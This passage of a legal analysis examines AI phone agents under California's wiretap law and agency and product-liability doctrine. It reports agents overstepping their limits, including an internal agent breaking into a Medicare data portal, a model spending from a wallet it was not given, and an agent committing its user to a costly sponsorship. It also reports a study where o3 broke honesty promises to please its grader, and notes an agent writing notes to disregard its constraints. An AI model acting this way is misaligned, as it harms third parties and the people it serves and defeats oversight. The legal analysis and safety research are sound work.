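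| Human review: staff or contractors read selected calls | Yes | Sometimes for years | Yes, for example to correct the model |
| Training set: examples for improving a model | Yes | Sometimes for years | Yes, this is a reuse |

Deleting one copy does not necessarily delete the others. OpenAI tells developers that it keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and stored conversations until the customer deletes them. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her own copy. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a consumer chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models the company has already trained.

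OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists several purposes for human review: customer support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving models. The company logs its employees' access. Other firms may see a call too. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiff in *Thompson* accuses SoundHound of sharing call data with outside contractors and processors.

Under section 631, the first stage helps determine whether the vendor read the call in transit, and the later stages help determine whether the vendor was a third party.

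### Training for one client or for all of them

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A vendor could fine-tune a model on one restaurant's calls so that it recognizes the restaurant's dish names, and let only that restaurant use the model. The vendor could also use the same calls to improve a model it sells to every client, as Taylor alleged ConverseNow did.

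Under the extension test, the outcome probably depends on this difference. A vendor that fine-tunes a model only for the restaurant resembles FullStory, which in *Graham* helped Noom analyze Noom's own data. A vendor that uses the calls to improve a shared model is using them for its own business, even if the restaurant also gets a better product.

The difference would probably not matter under the capability test, because a company that can train one client's model on the recordings can usually train another model on them.

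Sometimes only a setting separates the two kinds of training. OpenAI does not train its own models on business customers' data by default, but customers can choose to share API conversations and even the data they use for fine-tuning. Google's terms in *Ambriz* also let the client decide. Under Judge Lin's reasoning in that case, OpenAI's optional program could count as evidence against OpenAI even if the customer never joined. That would be odd, because it would penalize a company for asking permission.

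Vendors may also remove names and other identifying details before training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes steps to reduce the personal information in training data. Google can turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services regardless of a user's privacy settings.

De-identification protects callers, but it is a weak defense under section 631. The law protects what people say, whether or not a recording identifies them, and the vendor normally has to process the original words before it can remove names. Training on anonymous calls still benefits the vendor. The defense may be more useful in federal court, where a caller must show concrete harm.

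### Do models reproduce their training data?

Training would worry callers less if models learned only general patterns. But models also memorize some of their examples, and sometimes repeat them.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by asking them to continue published books. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word in one run. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 percent without a bypass, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent before refusing to continue. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 percent or less.

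Those results provide little evidence about phone calls, because a famous novel probably appears many times in a model's training data, while a particular pizza order appears once.

Studies of fine-tuning are more relevant. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on student essays containing personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with made-up patient identifiers. They split each collection in half and trained one model on each half. If the first model assigned a much higher probability to a patient's diagnosis than the second did, it had probably memorized that patient's record, since both models had learned the same general medicine.

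Memorization increased with longer training and smaller datasets. Developers often stop training when a model no longer improves on examples it has not seen. This removed much of the memorization but helped least with details that are rare and hard to predict, as sensitive information tends to be. The researchers also tested a penalty that discourages a model from learning patterns found in only one half of the data. It reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness.

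*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares four defenses and concludes that they still leave much room for improvement. It also suggests that small, specialized datasets may reduce memorization, contrary to what Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found.

A model may retain a detail it no longer reproduces. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues studied small models that had learned people's email addresses and were then trained on other text. Further fine-tuning on data with no genuine addresses raised the share of the original addresses the models could reproduce by 6 to 21 percentage points. The effect was much weaker for random pairings. Callers' phone numbers may also be harder to recover this way, because they resemble random pairings more than email addresses built from names do.

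A model can also memorize a conversation without being able to tell who took part in it. The test models in *Hubble* (2025) memorized chat histories that researchers had added to their training data, but could not reliably identify the persona behind a username.

Memorization is hard to prove in court. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that one model completed short Wikipedia passages from outside its training data about 24 percent as often as passages from within it. So if a caller gets an AI agent to complete her street address, the agent may only have guessed well. The researchers recommend comparing the result with similar text that the model could not have memorized. They also stress that failing to extract a passage does not show that it was absent from the training data, so a vendor cannot clear itself with a failed extraction.

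None of the three wiretap tests requires memorization. A vendor that trains a shared model on Taylor's call has used the call for itself even if the model retains nothing about her. Memorization matters more to the harm she can claim, since a shared model that has stored her address might output it to another restaurant's customer. It also makes the harm harder to undo, because deleting the recording does not remove what the model has stored.

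### What vendors promised in 2026

The largest vendors treat individuals' data differently from businesses' data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that all six chatbot developers whose policies it examines used people's chats for training. But OpenAI and Anthropic say they train on business customers' data only with permission.

Anthropic's consumer policy used to require consent for training. According to *Position* (2025), the company switched in September 2025 to training on consumer chats unless the user opts out. *Position* also reports that Google excluded paying customers' prompts from training but still used their feedback.

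The table compares the main terms. The business column covers customers who use the models through an API, except where it says otherwise.

| Vendor | Training on individuals' chats | Keeping individuals' chats | Training on business data | Keeping business data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in | Logs usually up to 30 days; some stored conversations until deleted |
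| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after deletion; de-identified training data up to 5 years | Only with permission | Usually up to 30 days; at least 30 days for the most capable models |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Paid prompts excluded in 2025, but not feedback | Separate terms for work accounts |

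These periods have exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a deleted chat that it has already de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a consumer chat, the company may keep the chat for two years and the resulting safety scores for seven. An OpenAI or Google user who has turned off training may still contribute a conversation by rating an answer in it.

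OpenAI's business terms protect a restaurant's callers only indirectly. OpenAI makes its promise to its API customer, which may be the AI agent's vendor rather than the restaurant. That vendor could keep its own recordings and train on them even if OpenAI deleted everything. The restaurant would need to check both companies' terms.

A vendor can also change its terms, and a court can override them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how The New York Times' copyright suit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

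### Is safety monitoring a use of the vendor's own?

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses to let it keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might, for instance, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one works. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers can temporarily use some of these models without this retention.

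By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Their access is more restricted than the support staff's in *Torres*, but the log discourages misuse without making it impossible. A vendor might therefore become a third party under the capability test because it lets reviewers open conversations for safety reasons.

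The extension test is harder to apply to safety monitoring, which lets the vendor enforce its own rules and protects the public, but can also reveal that someone has stolen the client's password. A court could reasonably treat this monitoring as part of providing the service, since the vendor is not exploiting the conversations commercially. But Section 631 has no express exception for safety monitoring, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

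### Whose memory is it?

Courts have not settled how persistent memory affects a vendor's status under section 631 either. The closest ruling is *Turner*, which involved Nuance's stored voice prints, but the court relied instead on Nuance's ability to improve its software. The following analysis is therefore an argument from the tests.

Suppose first that the restaurant keeps its regular customers' usual orders in its own database. The AI agent looks up a caller's record, uses it during the call and saves any changes there. The record resembles the tape in *Rogers*, because a participant in the conversation holds the only lasting copy. Processing the call may by itself make the vendor a third party under the separate-entity test, but the memory adds little to the case against the vendor.

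Suppose the vendor stores the same records on its servers and uses them only for that restaurant. The extension test would still treat the vendor as a tool. Under the capability test, that would depend on whether the vendor's staff or systems could use the records for something else. Edward Wilson's answering service also kept records, but his callers knowingly left their messages with it.

Long storage also gives a vendor more time to find another use for the data. A memory that lasts until someone deletes it is more likely than a 30-day log to still exist when the vendor changes its terms. Anthropic's consumer training setting covers new chats and old ones that a user resumes, so an earlier conversation can become training data when the user returns to it.

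The case against the vendor is strongest when memory follows a caller from one business to another. For example, a woman might tell a pizzeria's AI agent that she is pregnant and ask which cheeses are safe. When she phones a sushi restaurant that uses the same vendor a month later, the agent greets her by name and recommends the cooked dishes. This makes the vendor's product more attractive but doesn't benefit the pizzeria, much as NaviStone allegedly built marketing databases from visits to other companies' websites. The vendor should therefore be a third party to the pizzeria call under all three tests.

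The exemption in *Rogers* belongs to the people in a particular conversation, so the vendor cannot rely on it just because its clients want shared memory. Restaurants could ask the vendor to keep a common list of people who place fake orders, for example, and each would benefit from the others' reports. This makes the vendor's purpose look less selfish, but the sushi restaurant was not in the call to the pizzeria, so its interests cannot excuse the vendor's listening to that call.

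Memory that follows the person who deployed the AI agent is different. If a shopper's own assistant remembers her shoe size at every store, it is doing what she wants. The assistant's vendor could still become a third party by using the memory for its own purposes. The people she talks to also may not know that her assistant remembers them.

Shared memory can expose information even if the AI agent never repeats it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gave models unrelated tasks along with random selections of facts from a user's profile. The aim was to infer from the answers whether a particular fact, such as a pregnancy, had been in the selection. The paper concludes that stored memories can leak without being repeated word for word. Even without seeing the caller's record, the sushi restaurant might guess why the agent recommended cooked fish.

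### Removing the vendor's access

Judge Breyer gave no weight to ActiveProspect's contractual promise, so a vendor that wants to pass the capability test has to limit what it can actually do. Courts do not appear to have considered the following designs for AI agents.

The most complete solution is to run the model on the restaurant's own computers. This is possible with open-weight models because their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The developer then never receives the calls and is much like the manufacturer of Ulrich's recorder. This should satisfy even the separate-entity test, since no outside company hears the conversation. But the restaurant has to secure the recordings itself, and a contractor that maintains the system may keep a remote login. The AI agent may also send callers' details to outside companies, such as a payment processor,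 that have their own retention rules.

Under a zero-retention arrangement, the vendor processes the text on its own servers but does not keep it afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers, except for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse. OpenAI may still hold encrypted data on its servers for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks under similar agreements.

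Zero retention also conflicts with hosted memory. OpenAI's zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover its stored conversations or searchable document collections, so a restaurant that wants an AI agent with both memory and zero retention has to store the memory elsewhere.

It makes more sense to ask what the vendor could do with the system as it stood during the call than what it could do after changing the system. A strict judge might say that a zero-retention vendor is still capable of using calls because it could start saving them tomorrow, but every vendor can rewrite its software, so almost no hosted service could pass that test. Even under the narrower reading, the vendor's software reads the caller's words in transit.

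Encryption with keys that only the client holds protects stored data. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* warns customers that nobody can open such data without the keys, and that a customer who stops using the keys loses the data permanently. This protection is similar to the password-protected dashboard in the Converse case, but it does not hide the caller's words from the model during the call.

Vendors have begun to combine client-held data with automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep activity records in the client's own cloud account, under the client's keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the client, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI the type and severity of any misuse its software finds, but does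 not show employees the conversation.

These systems greatly reduce what a vendor's staff can do with a call, but software still examines it. Judge Breyer held in *Torres* that reading a message requires trying to understand it, and a program that looks for signs of a planned cyberattack arguably does that. If the program scans only stored records, the vendor can argue that the message is no longer in transit.

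Confidential computing goes further by protecting data while the model is using it. The processor isolates and encrypts the data so that the company operating the machine cannot see it. The client can use a check called remote attestation to confirm which software is running before sending anything. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, but that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, network operators and abuse monitoring, among others.

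In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that these techniques give stronger guarantees than a policy alone and can be audited, but lists software updates among the unsolved problems. An update could make the protected program send conversations out, so the check is most useful if someone independent has examined the program. A confidential system is most like a hosted tape recorder whose maker cannot play the tape, though the separate-entity test might still treat the vendor as a third party.

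All of these designs limit vendor-side training, because a vendor cannot learn from calls it cannot use. One compromise would be to train a copy of the model on each restaurant's computers and send the vendor only the updated parameters. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution that this does not solve the problem, because the parameters can contain memorized details.

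## What if the AI agent pursues objectives its deployer did not choose?

A vendor that cannot reuse any calls may still supply an AI agent that pursues an objective its deployer did not choose. Saying that such an agent has its own objectives can mean three different things. The vendor may have built in a goal, such as promoting products whose makers pay the vendor. The agent may pursue the deployer's goal by means the deployer would have refused. Or training may have produced an aim that nobody chose.

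A court needs a person or company to hold responsible, so it matters whether a vendor chose the agent's goal or the goal emerged from training by accident. If nobody chose it, the case depends on who should have prevented the harm or who should bear the risk of it.

### Goals the vendor builds in

Practice Fusion sold software in which doctors kept their patients' records. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer and let it help design alerts that doctors saw while treating patients. The manufacturer wanted to sell more of its extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

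The alerts were ordinary software, and a doctor could ignore them. But if what Christina Lee calls a "shadow principal" steers a shopping agent, the shopper may never see the alternatives to what the agent picks.

Practice Fusion had accepted the manufacturer's plan, so the goal behind its software's alerts was the company's own. Prosecutors therefore did not have to infer a goal from the software itself. The same reasoning should apply when a vendor builds a sales goal into an AI agent.

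### Means the AI agent picks

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship that he had not chosen and that cost 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes this case from a New York Times report.

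In a more serious case in June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12 but did not notify the responsible agency until September 10. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) indicates that the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

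The breach is one of 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In another incident, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model first questioned whether it had permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned."

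In all these cases a person set the task, and the misconduct was a way of completing it. OpenAI was both vendor and deployer of its internal agents, so its disclosures do not show how two separate companies would divide the blame. Heyneman's case is closer to the usual arrangement, in which the vendor and deployer are separate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 more incidents from public sources. Its compilers believe most of these incidents happened in real use, but the published accounts are often too brief to interpret with confidence.

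### Aims that nobody chose

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers wanted, or something else that happened to score well.

During training, a version of OpenAI's Astra model left itself notes 27 times to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. An OpenAI researcher considered this relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this attitude, though the notes do not establish that the model would have acted on it.

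More systematic evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. It examined whether models learn to do what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. This "reward-seeking" is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want.

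The researchers therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders preferred. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

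A late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a snapshot from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late snapshot's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

The researchers found a similar trend with trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it identified that authority.

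These snapshots had received no safety training, so they were not the product that customers used, and the tests mostly involved coding. The late snapshot broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it received any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Its honesty depended on what it predicted the grader wanted, which is worrying in an AI agent that will work where nobody is grading it.

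An agent's means can also be hard to separate from its aims, because a shortcut it takes to finish one task could become a general habit. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a model got around a government website's access controls to download hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of its answers correct. According to Forlini, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that rewarding successful cheating makes it more likely next time.

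### Detours and frolics

Agency law has an old rule for workers who depart from their employer's business. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case from 1834, a cart knocked down a pedestrian, and the cart's owner suggested that his servants had taken it off its route for their own purposes. The judge told the jury that the owner was liable if the driver had made a detour while on the owner's business, but not if the driver was on "a frolic of his own." The jury found for the pedestrian.

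Courts call an employee's minor deviation from work a detour and a complete departure a frolic. A pizza driver who stops for coffee between deliveries is on a detour, and the restaurant must normally pay if he carelessly hits someone on the way. If he abandons his deliveries and drives to another city to see a friend, he is on a frolic, and only he is liable.

Under the modern rule in section 7.07(2) of the current Restatement, an employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or when otherwise subject to the employer's control. An employee acts outside that scope when pursuing a separate activity without meaning to benefit the employer in any way.

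An employee who does the job badly or by forbidden means is therefore not on a frolic. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had forbidden this in writing but was still liable, because the driver was trying to win passengers for the company.

The Medicare breach looks much like that case if a court treats an AI agent like a servant. OpenAI wanted research on medical spending, and the agent broke into the portal to get it. OpenAI would not have approved, but the break-in still served the purpose OpenAI had set. Heyneman's sponsorship also served his goal of getting into Davos, but whether the contract bound him depends on the agent's authority, not on the scope of employment.

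A goal the vendor builds in can also serve the deployer. Suppose a sauce maker pays the vendor of a restaurant's AI agent to have the agent recommend its sauce, and the agent wrongly assures a caller with a nut allergy that the sauce is safe. The restaurant also profits from selling the sauce, so the recommendation is within the scope of the agent's work. The result might change if the agent sent callers to a rival restaurant that had paid the vendor. That would not serve the first restaurant's purposes, but it would not be a frolic either, because the agent would be doing what its vendor wanted, so the vendor should be responsible.

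If a salesman who cares only about his commission lies to close a sale, his employer is usually liable because the sale also benefits the employer. An AI agent that breaks a promise in order to finish its deployer's task is in a similar position, even if training has taught it to care only about its score. A frolic would require conduct further removed from that task. An agent might qualify if it acted on notes like Astra's and began phoning a restaurant's customers to talk about its own freedom.

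The restaurant might be liable even if the AI agent's conduct counted as a frolic. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal can be liable for a legal agent's false statements if the principal made it reasonable for outsiders to think the legal agent spoke for it, even when the legal agent acted entirely for its own benefit. A restaurant that lets an AI agent answer its phone gives callers good reason to think the AI agent speaks for the restaurant. If courts extended section 7.08 to software by analogy, the AI agent's objectives would hardly affect the claim of a caller who had relied on its false statement about nuts.

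### Can a test of intention work for software?

The exception in section 7.07(2) depends on what the employee intended, and it is unclear whether software intends anything. A lawyer might cite a model's written reasoning as evidence of intent. The reasoning in the wallet incident seems close to a confession, because it raised the problem of permission and then explained it away.

Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that its written reasoning often does not match its final action. Their method uses the model's behavior instead, but it requires retraining two copies of the model, which an injured caller could not do, and its results apply only to the kinds of tasks tested. The method is useful for studying models, but a court could seldom use it to decide why an agent said one false thing on one call.

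California courts have less need to answer this question. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the California Supreme Court said that an employee's wrong can be within the scope of employment even if the employee did not mean to serve the employer, but it must be sufficiently connected to the work. Under the state's model jury instruction, conduct is within the scope of employment if it is reasonably related to the employee's tasks, or reasonably foreseeable given the employer's business or the employee's duties. A jury could apply this test to an AI agent without deciding what objective the agent was pursuing. Giving callers information about a sauce is plainly related to taking orders.

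Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, would extend this approach to other areas of law. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they point out that many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. If software has none, companies might escape liability by using software where they once used people. They would therefore judge AI programs by objective standards, such as whether the conduct was reasonable, and hold the programs' designers and deployers responsible. The law already does something similar when it presumes that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

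They also argue that replacing a human legal agent with an AI program should not reduce the care a business owes. A reasonable employee who did not know what was in the sauce would check before answering. An AI agent that guessed would fall short of that standard, however the model produced the guess.

This standard is the best answer to the problem of intention, but courts would have to decide whom to compare the AI agent with. It may make fewer mistakes than a human receptionist and still make some that no human would. Comparing it with how a human receptionist would have handled the same call seems fairest to the caller, since she had no say in the restaurant's decision to use AI. The standard also does not determine whether the restaurant or the vendor should pay.

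### Control, authorization and deviation

Yao, who is at Stanford, tries to divide responsibility by examining the agent's log, the record of what people told it and what it did. A court would not classify the whole incident at once. It would look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a logged chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
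- Was the harmful step within the agent's stated functions and permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step, such as a large payment, that the agent took without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor when the log connects the harmful step to the person's goal, because the person chose the result and the agent chose the means. In that case, Heyneman would not automatically be responsible for the sponsorship. The companies that built or supplied the agent might be liable for letting it make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for approval. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent broad authority to pay.

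If no such chain exists, the agent is on what Yao calls a "computational frolic." The user is no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. The main example is a companion chatbot that drifts over many conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself.

The advantage of this framework is that logs are easier to examine than intentions. Under its test, the Medicare breach was not a frolic, because the log would presumably show that the agent was looking for spending data throughout. Yao also expects that the company with the most to lose will often control the log, and suggests that courts could hold missing or selective records against that company.

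An AI agent's activity log may not reveal a goal the vendor built in. If a shopping agent favors sellers who pay its vendor, its log might show an ordinary search followed by an ordinary purchase. The preference could be in the model's training or in hidden instructions, so the shopper's lawyer would need the vendor's contracts and training records too.

The comparison with an independent contractor also fits a restaurant less well than it fits Heyneman. The restaurant resembles Yao's user because it sets a goal and leaves the details to the software, but it also resembles Yao's deployer, who should have limited what the software could do. Treating the restaurant only as a user would reward it for supervising the agent as little as possible.

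Strict product liability generally covers injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses like Heyneman's. The caller with the allergy could rely on it if a court accepted that the AI agent was a product. Someone whose agent wasted her savings would probably need another kind of claim.

### Negligence and defective products

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, thinks the law needs smaller changes than this. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he uses "autonomy" to mean only that developers and deployers do not determine all of a system's behavior in advance, so even a spam filter that learns its rules from examples is autonomous. He concludes that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs refinement rather than an overhaul.

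On this view, a court can ask whether the vendor or deployer was negligent, or whether the vendor sold a defective product, without deciding whether the AI agent went on a frolic. Proving that a particular flaw caused the harm may be difficult, but Herbosch notes that courts face the same difficulty in medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment.

Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This refinement bears directly on aims that nobody chose. Under American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if the design itself is unsafe. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a design claim often requires proof that a safer design was practical.

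A court might extend that idea to a faulty grader. If the grader rewarded cheating by mistake, the resulting model differs from the one its developers meant to build, and the vendor would be liable without proof of carelessness. The vendor could reply that every copy of the model has the same flaw, which makes it look more like a flaw in the design. This reply has some force, and it could matter a great deal, because an injured customer may find it hard to show that a different training method would have prevented the harm.

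Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI from people who encounter it unknowingly. Heyneman chose his agent and could have limited its access to his money. A caller who thinks she is talking to a restaurant employee cannot take that kind of precaution, which is a reason to place more of the risk on the companies.

### Could both companies escape?

Calling an AI agent independent is risky because its deployer and vendor may each use the label to avoid liability to someone the agent injures. The deployer can say that the agent departed from its instructions, and the vendor can say that it neither chose nor foresaw what the agent did. When an employee causes a crash while driving for personal purposes, which tort law calls a frolic, the injured person can at least sue the employee. An AI agent can't be sued, so the injured person has a claim only if the deployer or vendor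 is liable.

California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars the most obvious defense, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A deployer that blamed its software for pursuing objectives the deployer did not choose would be making nearly the same argument, though it could still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

That evidence is becoming less convincing. Yao cites the view that failures of this general type are foreseeable even if nobody can predict a particular one, and OpenAI's disclosures support it. A business that gives an AI agent access to its bank account in late 2026 can hardly claim that nobody had heard of agents exceeding their permissions, although it could argue that a particular failure was unlikely enough to justify the risk.

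Section 1714.46 removes a defense but does not by itself make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for her claim. Suppose the restaurant tested its AI agent thoroughly, the vendor trained the agent with reasonable care, and the agent still gave the false assurance about the sauce. If the court also declined to treat the agent as a product, the caller might recover nothing. If a careless receptionist had given the same assurance, the restaurant would have had to pay, however well it had trained her.

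Ayres and Balkin's principle that a business cannot reduce its duty of care by replacing a person with software could close this gap. A court applying it would ask whether a receptionist who gave the same answer would have been negligent, and if so, hold the restaurant liable. The restaurant could then try to recover its loss from the vendor. The caller would not have to find out whether the answer resulted from the vendor's sales goal, a badly chosen shortcut or an accident of training.

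## Do the tests agree when applied to the same AI agent?

A California restaurant lets an AI agent answer its phone. The agent takes 2,000 orders a month and thanks every caller for calling the restaurant, and nobody mentions that another company made it. Here are four versions of this agent:

- Version A: The restaurant bought the software and runs it on its own server, where it also records the calls. The vendor receives nothing.
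- Version B: The vendor runs the agent on its own servers, deletes each call as soon as it ends, and may not train on calls.
- Version C: The vendor runs the agent and keeps the recordings, so that the agent can recognize callers when they phone this restaurant again. The contract forbids training, but the vendor's engineers can open the files.
- Version D: The vendor trains its shared model on the calls, lets its other clients' agents use what it remembers about callers, and steers callers toward products whose makers pay it.

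In each version, a caller with a nut allergy asks about a sauce, and the agent wrongly says it contains no nuts. She eats the sauce and falls ill. The restaurant had tested the agent with reasonable care and had given it a correct ingredient list.

The table gives the likely answers under California law. The first three columns of answers show whether the vendor is a third party to the call under section 631. The last three show whether the restaurant is liable for the caller's injury, depending on how a court sees the agent.

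| Version | Separate-entity test | Extension test | Capability test | Agent as instrumentality | Agent as servant | Agent as a contractor's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: restaurant's own server | No | No | No | Uncertain | Yes | Probably not |
| B: vendor keeps nothing | Yes | No | Probably not | Uncertain | Yes | Probably not |
| C: vendor keeps a memory for this restaurant | Yes | No | Probably | Uncertain | Yes | Probably not |
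| D: vendor uses the calls for itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain; likelier if the restaurant knew of the payments | Yes | Possibly, if the restaurant knew of the payments |

### Where the wiretap tests part

Each step from A to D changes the answer under a different wiretap test. Hosting the agent makes the vendor a third party under the separate-entity test. Keeping the calls probably makes it one under the capability test, and using them for its own purposes makes it one under the extension test.

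In version B, the vendor's servers receive every call, which is enough to make the vendor an independent party under the separate-entity test. Under the extension test, the vendor is only a tool because it takes nothing for itself. The capability test probably gives the same result, since nobody can train on deleted calls. These last two results require the deletion to be complete. If the vendor keeps error logs for 30 days and its engineers can read them, its position is much the same as that of the vendor in version C until the logs expire.

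Version C is the hardest to classify because the result depends on which test the judge adopts. The memory serves only this restaurant, so under the extension test the vendor resembles FullStory, which stored Noom's recordings for Noom. But the vendor's engineers can open the files, and Judge Breyer disregarded a similar contract in *Torres*.

Persistent memory also exposes a problem with the extension test. The vendor in version C could break its contract in June by training on a call from March. It was a tool when it took the call, but it would have to become a third party three months later. That is hard to reconcile with *Ribas*, where the violation was complete once Clark had listened. A judge could avoid this problem by looking only at the vendor's position in March, but the caller might then have no claim under section 631, because the use clause depends on an earlier unlawful tapping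 or reading.

The capability test avoids this because it settles the vendor's status at the time of the call, which is a good reason to use it when an AI agent remembers callers for months or years. Its drawback is that it classifies a vendor that keeps its promise the same way as one that breaks it.

California's privacy act comes closer to a compromise. A vendor's contract counts, but signing it may not be enough. Under the regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors*, a business that never enforces its contract or audits the vendor might be unable to claim that it had no reason to suspect misuse. A judge applying section 631 could similarly give weight to the ban in version C only if the restaurant checks that the vendor obeys it, though no court appears to have done so.

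The vendor in version D is a third party under every test, and either the training or the shared memory would be enough to make it one. Paid promotion is less clear. If the agent offers every caller the same brand of soda, the vendor earns money from the call without using anything the caller said. But if the agent infers that a caller is ordering for children and suggests a sponsored dessert, the vendor is profiting from what she said during the call. It should then be a third party under the extension test, even if it deletes the recording immediately afterward.

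### Where the views of the allergy advice part

The answers about the injury hardly change between versions, because they depend on who controls the agent's work and who was careless, not on what happens to the recordings.

If the agent is the restaurant's tool, the result depends on whether the court examines the care taken by the agent or by the restaurant. A reasonable receptionist with a correct ingredient list would not have guessed, but the restaurant chose and tested the software carefully. The caller could also argue breach of warranty. Under ordinary sales law, a seller's factual statement about its goods can be a warranty, which makes the seller liable if the statement is false, even if the seller was careful.

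Under the servant comparison, the restaurant pays no matter how careful it was, but the caller would first have to persuade a judge to apply that rule to software.

If the agent is a contractor's product, the careful restaurant is probably not liable, and the caller would have to sue the vendor.

That "probably not" is the least certain answer in the table. The restaurant could still be liable under section 7.08 of the Restatement if the vendor is its legal agent and callers had good reason to think the vendor spoke for it. According to the complaint in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), ConverseNow's assistants gave callers a name and said they were employees of the store. A restaurant that allows this would have trouble arguing that an injured caller should have known she was dealing with another company's product.

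Version A is the least likely to lead to a section 631 claim, but it may be the riskiest for the restaurant when someone is hurt. The restaurant runs the software itself, so it decides when to install updates and whether to keep using an agent that makes mistakes, which makes it harder to blame a contractor.

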